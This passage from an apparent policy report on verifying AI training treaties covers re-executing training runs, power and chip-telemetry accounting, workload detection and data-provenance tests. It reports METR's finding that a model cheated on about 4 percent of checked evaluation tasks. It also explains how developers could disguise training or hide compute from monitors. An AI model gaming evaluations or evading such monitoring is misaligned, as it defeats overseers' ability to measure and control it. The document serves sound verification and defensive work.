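How many segments to repeat depends on how much of the transcript is false. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the company faked 20 of them. If the cluster repeats 50 at random, it has a little under a two-in-three chance of including at least one fake. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, repeating those 50 segments would take about 1.3 million chip-hours, or 55 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips. An interview can make this more efficient. If an engineer mentions that something odd happened on the ninth day, the cluster can repeat the segments from that day first.

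Random sampling works badly when the lie is in a single place. A company could join the end of one run to the start of another and present them as one. Only the segment at the join would be false, so an inspector who repeated 50 of 1,000 segments would have a 5 percent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues, who call this "glue-ing", recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the parameters. The start of the run needs its own test. Shavit would require developers to generate the initial parameters from a short number with a public formula, so that inspectors can reproduce them. For the March run, the inspector could use that test to answer the question about last year's model directly, as long as the rule was in force when the run began.

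### What later work changed

Much of the research since 2023 is about making an honest re-run match the original. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. With three-digit numbers, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. Different chips add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains how these differences can grow over a run until a correct repeat ends with a different model. *Verde* (2025) offers a software library that fixes the order of operations on all hardware. *OVIG* (2026) treats exact repetition as impractical in heavily optimized training and accepts small differences up to a limit found by experiment. Accepting small differences is easier on developers, but it lets a cheat make changes that stay within the limit.

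*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to collect evidence from every step of a training run. The training program records a compact fingerprint of the model at each update and links the fingerprints in a chain, so that nobody can later change one unnoticed. Verifiers then repeat a random selection of updates. Liu and Sharma tested the method on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the largest about 1/200 the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Training a 2-billion-parameter model took up to 19 percent longer. They designed the method to let researchers check each other's claims, and the practical version relies on disguised software on the trainer's own machine, which they assume the trainer can't forge. A government with full control of the machine would be harder to guard against.

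Shavit expected developers to accept a verification overhead of 1 percent far more readily than one of 20 percent. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a run followed the declared procedure without revealing it, but *OVIG* still considers them too computationally intensive for routine training of large models.

Some recent proposals would collect evidence from the hardware. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP, isn't enough to catch covert development. MIRI's working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would link each pass through a model to the hardware it ran on and the time it ran, and repeat some of the computations on several different trusted machines. Such records would make it much easier to check an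 engineer's statement that a job ran on a certain night.

Nobody has proved that a rich and determined developer can't construct a false transcript that passes the tests. A state might be willing to double the computing used for a forbidden run to make it look legal. Baker and colleagues describe other tricks, including training code that overwrites the parameters with values prepared in advance. Many of these tricks fail if the developer is required to use a random starting point and a random data order, but researchers have done only limited testing of these defenses. The developer must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests inspectors will use, which gives the inspectors an advantage.

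Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the data doesn't exist until the model produces it, so the developer can't commit to it at the start and inspectors can't require a random order. Inspectors might instead check how the model generated the data. Until such checks are reliable, people who worked on reinforcement learning should get more of the interview time. Useful questions include how many rounds of training there were, which checkpoint each round started from, and what graded the answers.

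Keeping the details of a run secret is also an unsolved problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that the information needed to repeat a run could one day be as sensitive as the location of a country's nuclear weapons. The trusted cluster could report only a pass or a fail, but both governments would have to believe that it leaks nothing else.

### What the engineers can add

Partial re-execution tests the runs that a developer has declared. In Shavit's scheme, a hash with no matching transcript would point to an undeclared run, but many older chips lack the necessary security features, and some chips would be exempt. An undeclared run on those chips could leave inspectors with nothing to re-execute, though an engineer might still mention the run in an interview.

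Inspectors can use the names of training runs to find undeclared ones. Suppose an inspector asks what the team called the March run, and the engineer says "M4". The inspector can then ask what happened to M1, M2 and M3. They may have been small tests or failures that the team stopped after a few hours. But if M3 ran for two weeks and the declaration doesn't mention it, the inspectors have found a run for which they never received any records. They can ask for its checkpoints, or for the code history from those two weeks if the company has deleted the checkpoints. The question about abandoned runs also belongs in every interview, because a company may honestly leave out a failed run it regards as unimportant, and one that broke the rules may call a successful run a failure.

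Engineers can also explain oddities in the records that inspectors already have. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* contains a few, although the team had good reason to be careful. It says the learning rate was gradually lowered to zero over the last 40 million tokens of training. At 16 million tokens per batch, that would be only two and a half batches. The figure is probably a slip for 40 billion, the amount the team used for a similar phase in a smaller experiment. The paper also attributes 30.1 percent of unexpected interruptions to faulty chips, but its count of 148 out of 419 is 35 percent. Software that compares declarations with logs would flag both discrepancies. A member of the team could quickly explain them, and inspectors could check her explanations against the checkpoints and incident log.

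Some discrepancies have physical causes. Six of the 419 unexpected interruptions came from silent data corruption, in which a chip calculates a wrong result without reporting an error. If a company trained through such a fault without noticing, repeating that segment on healthy chips wouldn't match the transcript, even if it was honest. An engineer may remember that a server behaved strangely that week and that a technician replaced it. Inspectors should trust her account more if the incident log mentioned the server before the mismatch came up. If she mentions the fault only after learning which segment failed, they should ask for the replaced chip or repeat the segments on either side.

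Interviews can also help detect padded declarations. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer can falsely account for unexplained chip-hours by claiming to have run the same job more often than it did, or by adding calculations to the code that the chips never performed. Arithmetic alone won't catch this, because the developer chooses the padding to make the totals fit. But a team that really trained the same model four times would have had a reason, and its members should remember what changed between attempts. An inspector can ask each of them separately why the third attempt was necessary.

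## Questions about compute allocation, checked against chip logs and power records

Even if inspectors confirm every training run that a company has declared, the company's chips may have had time for another one. Consider a site with 16,384 H100 chips, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Over 90 days they supply:

16,384 chips × 90 days × 24 hours ≈ 35.4 million chip-hours

A declared run the same size as Meta's accounts for about 26.3 million of these chip-hours, equivalent to using the whole site for 67 days. At the same speed of 400 trillion operations per second, the other 9 million chip-hours could supply about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirteen times the MIRI draft's limit for a new model. Most of that time probably went to ordinary work, such as answering users' requests, but the company has to show that it did.

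The account of how a site used its compute has to cover nearly all of its chip-hours. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 694,000 chip-hours, only 2 percent of the site's total. A 1 percent error in the accounts could leave about 5 × 10^23 FLOP unaccounted for, which is half the limit for a new model and five times the limit for post-training.

A run of 10^24 FLOP could occupy all 16,384 chips at the site for 42 hours, or 322 of them for the full 90 days. The engineers on duty would remember a weekend when every other job stopped, but if the run used only 322 chips, perhaps only the technician who looks after those racks would know.

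### What to ask

Cluster managers decide which jobs run on which machines, and team leads ask them for chips. Technicians know the machines themselves.

| Question | Whom to ask | What inspectors can check the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Who can assign chips to a job or move it up the queue? | Cluster managers | The accounts that have this permission, and the history of changes to the queue |
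| Roughly what share of the chips went to training, experiments and serving users each month? | Cluster managers | Job records, added up by project |
| How many chips did your team ask for, and how many did it get? | Team leads | The team's requests and its jobs |
| Which projects gained or lost chips, and who decided? | Cluster managers and team leads | Budgets, and job records from before and after the change |
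| What was running on the second weekend of March? | Staff on duty that weekend | Power records and job records |
| Which machines can run work without going through the job system? | Technicians | A count of the machines, and the meters on their racks |
| Which chips were off or under repair? | Technicians | Repair tickets and deliveries of spare parts |

Inspectors can add up the team leads' answers and compare the total with the manager's. Suppose the manager says that 2,900 chips ran experiments during the 23 days after the declared run. Five team leads, interviewed separately, each choose the range of 200 to 400 chips, for a total of at most 2,000. That leaves at least 900 chips unaccounted for, and in 23 days they could have performed about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The manager may have included a sixth team or counted chips that teams reserved but never used, so the inspectors should ask which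 teams make up the 2,900.

Team leads may not remember their exact share of the chips, but they probably remember losing some of it. If one says half her chips went to a priority project in April, some other project in the chip logs should have gained that many. If none did, the inspectors know roughly when the missing project began and how large it was.

Some machines may be outside the normal job system for ordinary reasons. They could be new servers under test, spares, or machines on loan to another department. Suppose each server holds eight chips, so the declared 16,384 chips fill 2,048 servers. If inspectors count 2,090 servers in the hall, the extra 42 contain 336 chips, enough for the slow version of the hidden run while the job records look normal.

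To protect the company's plans, managers should give these answers in the agreed ranges and refer to projects by number.

### What chip logs and power records contain

The most useful chip log for an interviewer is the job record kept by the software that assigns work to machines. It typically lists each job's name, who started it, which machines it used, and when it began and ended. An interviewer can use it to confirm that a job with a certain name ran on a given night, but may not learn much about the work from the name.

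Chips also have built-in counters that measure how hard the chip is working. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of them once a second: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Reading the counters doesn't slow the chip or expose the model and its training data. Over 90 days, the example site would produce about 1.1 trillion readings, so inspectors would need software to find the hours worth asking about.

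The company controls the job records and the software that reads the chips' counters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) warns that an operator could report readings it never took, or replay readings from a permitted job. Preventing this would require chips that protect the readings from tampering by their owner, and the hardware and software for that don't exist yet, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

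Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and measured the current 10 million times a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that a large site is more likely to have meters on its racks or its main supply, taking about ten readings a second.

| Record | Level of detail | Who controls it |
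|---|---|---|
| Job records | Each job, with start and end times | The company |
| Chip counters | Each chip, about once a second | The company, unless the chip protects the readings |
| Current probe | One chip, up to millions of times a second | Inspectors |
| Server or rack meter | A group of chips, about ten times a second | Inspectors, if they install it |
| Site meter | Everything on the site, about ten times a second | Inspectors or the electricity supplier |

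A few standard meters can measure a whole data center's power use, but inspectors then have to subtract the electricity used for cooling and other equipment. Baker and colleagues note that measuring thousands of individual chips precisely may require changing the server design. As a compromise, inspectors could put a meter on the unit that distributes power to each server. They would also need cameras and tamper-evident packaging, and would have to search for hidden cables and unmetered generators. In return, the company could take apart a random sample of the meters to make sure they record only power use.

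### Three forms of compute accounting

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to estimate how much of a site's computing the declared work accounts for. All three depend on other methods, such as partial re-execution, to confirm that the declared work took place.

**Assume efficient execution.** Inspectors use the meters to count the hours in which chips were active, then calculate how many of those hours the declared work needed:

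explained chip-hours = declared model operations ÷ (top speed per hour × MFU)

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations the model needs. Inspectors should assume a high MFU, because a company that trained faster than they assumed could use the spare chip time for something else. Baker and colleagues say that developers commonly reach about 50 percent in training. At that rate, the declared run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP accounts for 21.3 million chip-hours instead of 26.3 million. An honest company that reached only 40 percent has to account for the other 5 million, perhaps by showing the speeds in its training log.

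Serving users is harder to account for because its efficiency varies more. Suppose the company used its 405-billion-parameter model to process 2 trillion tokens for users. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which would take 1.1 million chip-hours at 40 percent MFU but 4.5 million at 10 percent. An engineer who runs the service could say which figure is closer and why. For example, MFU might be low because the company kept spare chips ready so that users wouldn't have to wait.

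**Estimate operations from power.** Inspectors multiply the power draw by the chips' efficiency and add up the result over time:

total hardware operations = ∫ power × efficiency dt

Power is in watts, and a watt is a joule per second, so multiplying power by time gives joules. Efficiency is therefore in operations per joule, although Baker and colleagues write it as operations per watt.

The declared work then explains:

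explained hardware operations = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts operations that a chip repeats, while model FLOP utilization (MFU) does not. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. A program that repeats the entire forward calculation performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so HFU ÷ MFU is 1.33. If inspectors allowed for this repetition and the program didn't do it, the company could hide other computation a third as large as the training run. Inspectors should assume a ratio close to 1, or agree with the company on a maximum that it promises not to exceed. Requiring a ratio of exactly 1 would make training considerably less efficient, but it suits serving, where chips don't normally repeat operations.

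At 700 watts per chip, the declared run uses 18.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 6.6 × 10^13 joules. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations per second at that power performs 5.7 × 10^11 operations per joule, which gives the declared total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. But if the true efficiency is 10 percent higher, the same electricity is enough for another 3.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly four times the draft's limit for a new model.

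**Match physical signatures.** Different kinds of work produce different patterns of power use and data traffic. Inspectors can count only the hours that match the pattern of verified work:

explained chip-hours = chip-hours with the expected signature

Verifiers can learn what pattern the declared work produces by running that work on similar chips of their own or by recording the pattern at the company's site. This method could also detect that a company has found a faster way to train, if the change alters the pattern.

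With any of these methods, Scher and Thiergart would have the company use the result to argue that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. At the example site, the company would have to explain 98 percent of the hours to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, and 99.8 percent to rule out post-training of 10^23 FLOP.

### Why power alone does not give operations

According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, and its power draw doesn't change in proportion. Moving numbers to and from memory also takes electricity, and a chip uses some power even when idle. The energy for each operation also depends on the voltage, the values being multiplied and the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. An A100, an older Nvidia chip, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers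 and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

These differences give a cheat room to hide work. Suppose each declared operation costs between 1.0 and 1.3 units of energy, and the company declares 100 operations. A reading of 130 units could come from 100 expensive operations. It could also come from 100 cheap ones and another 30 that the company didn't declare. In general:

hidden operations ≤ (cost range × declared operations + uncertain overhead) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

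The energy range for each declared operation is the most energy it could use minus the least, and the overhead includes cooling and idle power. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100s. In the worst case, a power meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. It is a cautious upper limit, since there may be no real schedule that reaches all the worst values at once. They also found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity.

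Inspectors can narrow the range by making the company declare its number format and by repeating the declared work at the same voltage and clock speed. Under the strictest restrictions, the upper limit on the hidden fraction fell to 0.059. If that fraction applied to the example site, about 7 × 10^24 operations could still go unnoticed, seven times the limit for a new model. Even this figure assumes a perfect meter and a truthful declaration of the work the company ran. Power accounting can therefore expose a very large hidden project, but it is too imprecise to enforce the MIRI draft's thresholds on a site of this size.

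### Explaining the nine million chip-hours

Power records are better at showing whether chips were busy at all. Suppose an idle chip draws about 100 watts, the meters measure only the chips, and the company's staff give these explanations for the 23 days after the declared run ended.

| Explanation | Chip-hours | Energy at 700 watts | Energy if the explanation is true | Other evidence to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
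| 8,000 chips served users | 4.4 million | 3.1 GWh | Up to 3.1 GWh | Customers' invoices and a sample of saved requests |
| 2,900 chips ran experiments | 1.6 million | 1.1 GWh | Up to 1.1 GWh | Checkpoints and the team leads' answers |
| 800 chips were off for repair | 0.4 million | 0.3 GWh | Almost none | Repair tickets and the supplier's deliveries |
| 4,684 chips were idle | 2.6 million | 1.8 GWh | 0.3 GWh | Whether other jobs were waiting |
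| **Total** | **9.0 million** | **6.3 GWh** | **Up to 4.5 GWh** | |

If the meters show 6 GWh, many of the chips that were supposedly idle or under repair must have been working. If they show 4.4 GWh, all four explanations are plausible, but the 8,000 chips that were supposedly serving users might have been training a model instead. At the speed of the declared run, those chips could have performed about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

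Team leads can help test whether the idle chips were really idle. AI chips are expensive, and few companies would leave thousands of them unused while their own researchers waited. If a team lead remembers her jobs waiting in the queue for days that month, the inspectors should ask the cluster manager why he didn't give her the idle chips. He may have a good answer, such as a network fault that cut off part of the hall. If there was a fault, the technicians should remember it too.

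To test the claim about serving users, inspectors can ask on-duty staff when the service was busiest. Demand from people usually rises during their day and falls at night, though AI agents that work around the clock could flatten the pattern. Power use can also hint at whether chips are training models or serving users. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3 percent of the power capacity spare at its peaks, compared with about 21 percent for inference. Chips that run close to their limit all day might be serving a very popular model, but inspectors have reason to ask about them.

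The company may also say that some of the chips ran other scientific work, such as a weather simulation. Inspectors would need to adapt partial re-execution of AI training to check this claim, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the company could instead move such work to ordinary processors. The company could also let inspectors examine the code. It would be useful to interview a scientist who used the results, especially one who works elsewhere.

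### Recognizing training from sensors

During training, the program regularly pauses its main calculations to update the model's parameters. This update tends to draw less power than the calculations before and after it, and serving the model involves no such step. Researchers have used this and other differences to train classifiers, programs that use measurements to infer what kind of work a chip is doing.

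Rahman and Tajdari tested 162 kinds of work on nine models of Nvidia chip, using only the built-in counters. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings with their probe, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Both teams then disguised training as something else and tried to detect it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the third form of compute accounting on one H200. He recorded the chip's supply current while it served a small model and while it was idle, then had software flag any pattern that didn't resemble those recordings, so the software needed no examples of forbidden work. It caught all 188 bursts of training he had hidden among periods of serving, typically within three seconds.

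The published evidence on site meters comes from simulations. When many chips train a model together, they calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues wrote software that tracks this rhythm, even if it drifts, using only two power readings a second.

| Test | Where it measures | Result without disguise | Result with disguise |
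|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, disguised work included | 43–87% on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% on the hardest case, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Power supply of one H200 | At least 99.9% of training recordings flagged | At least 99.9% flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site meter | At least 96% of runs detected in five minutes | At least 87% detected over a day |

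These percentages measure slightly different things, so they don't show which method is best, but they do show that disguise matters. Disguise also makes training take more computing. The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A run of 10^24 FLOP slowed that much would need between 2.7 and 6.4 percent of the example site's chip-hours instead of 2 percent, leaving a larger gap in the accounts. In the simulated data center, the only successful disguise required roughly two to nearly four times as much computing to train a model equally well.

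False alarms could overwhelm the interviewers. Kimpson's monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but at that rate, 16,384 chips with a monitor each would produce about 1,900 an hour. Interviewers couldn't ask staff about every alarm, so they would have to concentrate on those that last a long time or affect many chips at once. Kimpson used a model with only 168 million parameters, and nobody knows how well the method would work on thousands of chips running a large model.

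The monitor's reliability depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left a permitted kind of work out of the recording, the monitor raised constant alarms, which made the mistake obvious. When the recording secretly included some training, the monitor could miss later training. Inspectors can test the monitor by running a known training job, but some monitors based on such recordings would still pass.

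Interviews could help here. Before the recording, inspectors should ask several team leads to list the kinds of work they run, so that none are left out. Afterwards, they should ask the technicians who prepared the chips what was running at the time and who else could log in. A technician might, without realizing it matters, mention a maintenance job that started halfway through the recording.

A site meter has a different weakness because it detects a regular rhythm in power use, not training itself. Other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it, and the rhythm alone doesn't reveal a model's size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and serving could also become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, chips may spend most of their time generating answers, which looks much like serving. An engineer could say where the answers went. If they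 went only to a grading program, the chips were probably training a model.

### Network taps and readiness

Inspectors could learn more from the data that chips send each other than from the chips' power draw. A network tap copies this traffic so that inspectors can check it against the declared work. Both sides would have to examine the tap first, and a secure computer would have to analyze the copies without leaking them.

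Network taps are still at an early stage of development. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya's report on a Berkeley workshop of about 40 specialists, describes plans for small demonstrations using either programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or custom chips, which are easier to secure. The participants also discussed how to handle encrypted traffic, which a tap can copy but not read. The report contains no measurements of how well taps work, so their accuracy can't yet be compared with that of power sensors.

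Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the network's speed, which is simpler. In one of their examples, chips in groups of 128 have fast connections to each other but very slow ones outside the group. The groups can still send text to users, but they can't exchange data quickly enough to train a large model together. Inspectors would then want to know who can change the cables or network settings, and whether anyone has done so since the last visit.

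In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 1, 2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, surveyed the technical tools and concluded that they weren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training would therefore probably have to begin by shutting data centers down. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work also cautions that indirect methods such as power measurements are difficult to make robust against cheating. Until the tools are ready, inspectors at a data center that is still running would depend heavily on job records, ordinary electricity meters and the people who maintain them.

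### Records held by different people

A company can falsify its own job records, but it is harder to make them agree with records that other people hold. Suppose the job records show that a site's 16,384 chips sat idle on the second weekend of March. At 100 watts each, idle chips would draw about 1.6 megawatts in total. If the electricity supplier's meter shows the site drawing more than 11 megawatts all weekend, close to what the chips use at full power, the job records are probably wrong. To find out what was running, the inspectors can interview the engineers on duty, the technician who watched the cooling system and the team leads whose jobs had to wait.

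Each additional record also involves another person. To support a false story about that weekend, the company would need help from the supplier's staff or have to alter the supplier's data without their noticing. A cooling contractor may have kept his own notes. If the company claims it was serving customers, some of them should have invoices for that weekend.

Comparing records can be inexpensive. Rahman and Tajdari checked one chip's power readings against those from an ordinary smart plug on 49 kinds of work. At a data center, inspectors could regularly compare the chip counters in a few racks with the meters on those racks' power supply, and ask the technicians about any difference while they still remember the day.

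Records that look different may not be independent. The project totals, internal bills and monthly summary for managers may all come from the same job records, so a single false entry would appear in all of them. Inspectors should ask each record keeper where the figures come from, who can edit them and who would notice a change. They should also collect a hash of each day's records, as they would for the logs of AI agents.

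A government determined to cheat may control the electricity supplier as well as the company. Records held by customers and suppliers in other countries are then more valuable, because the government can't easily get them changed. A foreign customer's invoice can show how many tokens the company processed for that customer that weekend, and inspectors can use this to work out how many of the 8,000 chips the work needed.

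## Questions about data and capability results

Chip logs and power records show how much work the chips did, but contain very little information about what a model learned. Two training runs of the same size can leave almost identical records and produce models of very different ability, partly because of the data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. Neither improvement would have shown up in power records. These runs were 100,000 times smaller than the MIRI draft's limit for a new model, so the exact figures may not hold for large ones.

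If an agreement bans certain training data or requires safety tests, inspectors need other ways to check the data and the results.

### What to ask about data

According to *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), developers who published descriptions of their models typically made only general claims about their data that nobody could verify, especially about the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A treaty declaration would have to list the sources and amounts of data, and inspectors could then ask about both when interviewing the staff who collected and prepared it.

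| Question | What inspectors can check the answer against |
|---|---|
| Which sources supplied the most text? | The data files, licenses and invoices |
| Roughly how many tokens came from each source, and how many times did the model read them? | File sizes, and the token count saved with each checkpoint |
| Did a filter remove the banned subjects, and who checked that it worked? | The filter's code, run again on a sample |
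| What share of the text did AI models write, and which models? | Job records from before the training run |
| Did any text come from another company's model? | That company's invoices and usage records |
| Who wrote the reinforcement-learning tasks, and what subjects did they cover? | The task files and contractors' invoices |
| Did anyone add data after the run started? | The code history, and a hash of the dataset taken before the run |

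Token counts are the easiest to check. Suppose the declaration for the March run lists 30 billion parameters and 2.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. English text averages roughly four bytes per token, so the files should take up about 11 terabytes. If they take up only 4, either the model must have been trained on most of the text more than once or the declaration is wrong. An engineer who prepared the data would know whether the team repeated it.

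The questions about AI-written text could also lead inspectors to an undeclared model. Developers often train a model on answers from a stronger one, which gives the weaker model abilities that its own compute wouldn't explain. If an engineer says the answers came from "the big model" and the company has declared nothing larger than the March model, the inspectors should ask for the big model's records.

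In reinforcement learning, the tasks show what the developer wanted the model to learn. A few thousand tasks about breaking into computer networks may be more revealing than a trillion tokens of ordinary web pages. Because the tasks are valuable, the engineer could protect them by describing them only by subject, using an agreed list.

### Checking the declared data

Baker and colleagues describe several ways to validate a dataset on a secure computer that doesn't show it to the inspectors.

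The simplest check is to count how often each token appears, as codebreakers do with letters. Suppose an agreement bans training on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. DNA has a four-letter alphabet, and a company could disguise a sequence by replacing each letter with a common English word. A count would expose this, because the text would consist of only four words. A better disguise would use thousands of words in natural proportions. To detect that, inspectors could test how accurately an existing language model, used as a reference, predicts the data. The disguised words wouldn't form sentences, so they would be much harder to predict than real English. Inspectors could also have a capable AI model read the data and look for anything suspicious.

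All three checks can raise false alarms about honest data in a rare language or from an unusual field. Text written by AI models also makes normal data harder to define.

Tracing a random sample of documents to their origins depends less on what the text looks like. For each document, the company could show where it appears in a public dataset, ask the supplier to confirm having provided it, or produce the program that generated it. If 1 percent of the documents came from a forbidden source, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the share were 0.01 percent, the chance would be only 3 percent, even though 0.01 percent of the March data is 280 million tokens, as much text as a few thousand books.

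A supplier might also lie for the company, or someone might plant disguised data in a public dataset before the company downloads it. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only public datasets old enough that planting data in them would take impractically long, though models trained on old data may perform worse. They also suggest storing material securely until better methods exist, so a company planning a violation that lasts for years would have to worry about future tests as well as current ones.

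### Data that uses chip-hours

If a company used its own models to write part of the training data, the work must appear in its compute accounts. Suppose the company says that a model with 70 billion parameters wrote a tenth of the March data, or 280 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this took about 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers usually throw away much of what their models write, so suppose the team kept one text in four and generated 1.12 trillion tokens in all:

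2 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.12 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Generating the data on H100 chips takes 110,000 chip-hours at 40 percent utilization and 440,000 at 10 percent. The difference of 330,000 chip-hours is nearly as large as the March run, which took 360,000. A company could therefore hide most of a second run of that size by claiming it generated data inefficiently. Inspectors should ask what share of the text the team kept and how fast the generating model ran, then compare the answers with the job records and repeat a small part of the generation.

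The dates must also be consistent. Synthetic text used in training on 1 March must already have existed, so the chip-hours used to generate it should appear in the accounts for February or earlier. If those accounts contain no such job, the text may have come from another company's model or from an undeclared site.

### Testing what the model trained on

Checking the declared files doesn't show whether the model was trained on them, or whether it was also trained on other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, raises the problem of a developer that trains first on its own private collection and then on the trust's data. The trust would have to verify that the developer used no other dataset.

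In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a set of tests, which they call "proof of training data", to check whether a model was trained on the declared data. Inspectors start from a training transcript, as in Shavit's inspection scheme, and run the tests on its checkpoints. Because repeating parts of the run takes a lot of computation, Choi and colleagues looked for tests that need less, so that inspectors could apply them to every part.

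Their main test relies on the fact that a model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. They measure this as:

memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on the text being tested

Held-out text is similar text that the developer kept out of the training run. Suppose the model's average loss on it is 3.0. Before the model trains on a batch of pages, its loss on them is also about 3.0, so memorization, the gap between the two losses, is close to zero. Immediately afterwards the loss on those pages might be 2.9, which gives a memorization of 0.1, and the gap fades over the following weeks. If the developer declares that it used those pages between the eighth and ninth checkpoints, memorization should peak at the ninth. Fake checkpoints made by averaging two real ones don't show this pattern.

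A related test estimates how much of the declared data the developer skipped. For each page, inspectors calculate how much memorization rose between the checkpoints before and after it. They then find the value that only the lowest 10 percent of held-out pages fall below. Suppose that, among pages the model really trained on, 1 percent fall below the same value. If the developer secretly skipped half the pages, the share below the value would be:

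(0.5 × 1%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 5.5%

Dividing 5.5 by 10 gives 0.55, so the developer skipped at most 55 percent of the pages. In the experiments, this upper limit was close to the true share for honest training, and the test could distinguish honest segments from segments with even small omissions.

Choi and colleagues also wanted to prevent a developer from training on one dataset and later finding a harmless one that fits the same checkpoints. Under their proposal, the developer would hash every item in the dataset and combine the hashes into a single number, which determines both the initial parameters and the order of the data. Changing one letter on one page would produce a completely different order, so a developer would have no better method than guessing to find a second dataset that fits.

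The tests use about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 400,000 chip-hours, or 17 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips.

Undeclared data is harder to detect because inspectors can't test the model on text they don't have. Choi and colleagues added 5 percent computer code to one segment of a training run on web text. The memorization test missed it, although the parameters changed unusually much in that segment, and repeating the segment confirmed that something was wrong. A cheating developer could avoid the unusual change by skipping as much declared data as it added. The tests would also miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and inspectors who repeated segments at random would probably miss it too. An engineer who remembers which week a late delivery of data arrived could tell inspectors which segments to check.

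Choi and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens, using about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and also tested published models of up to 1 billion parameters. Memorization was easier to detect in larger models, which is encouraging. But memorization was weaker near the end of training, when developers such as Meta give extra weight to their best data. Two years later, Baker and colleagues considered the random data order a powerful defense, except in reinforcement learning.

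### What to ask about capability results

A developer can declare its data truthfully and still misrepresent what the model can do. The staff who test and use the model are the best people to ask about its capabilities.

| Question | What inspectors can check the answer against |
|---|---|
| Does anyone at the company use a model that beats every declared model on the agreed tests, and since which month? | The list of models that staff can open, and a new test |
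| Which tests did your team run but not report? | Evaluation logs and the chip-hours used for testing |
| How many attempts did the model get, and which tools could it use? | The settings saved with each result |
| Which result surprised the team most, from the agreed list of tests? | Messages from that week, and a repeat of the test |
| What work do staff give the model that they didn't give its predecessor? | Access permissions and usage records |

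A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out the model's abilities. METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much this can matter. The evaluators estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. They then varied parts of the method to see how the estimate changed.

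| Method | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's main method | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Leaving out seven flawed tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Counting attempts in which the model cheated as successes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | about 5 hours 15 minutes |
| Running the model in OpenAI's Codex software instead of METR's | less than 1 hour |

The last estimate comes from a slightly different set of tasks. Cheating attempts made up about 4 percent of the runs that METR checked for cheating, but counting them as successes added more than an hour to the estimated time horizon. If an agreement required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above three hours, a developer could choose a method that put its model above or below that limit without reporting a false number. The agreement should therefore specify the tasks, tools and number of attempts. Inspectors should still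 ask staff whether they know of a setup that works better.

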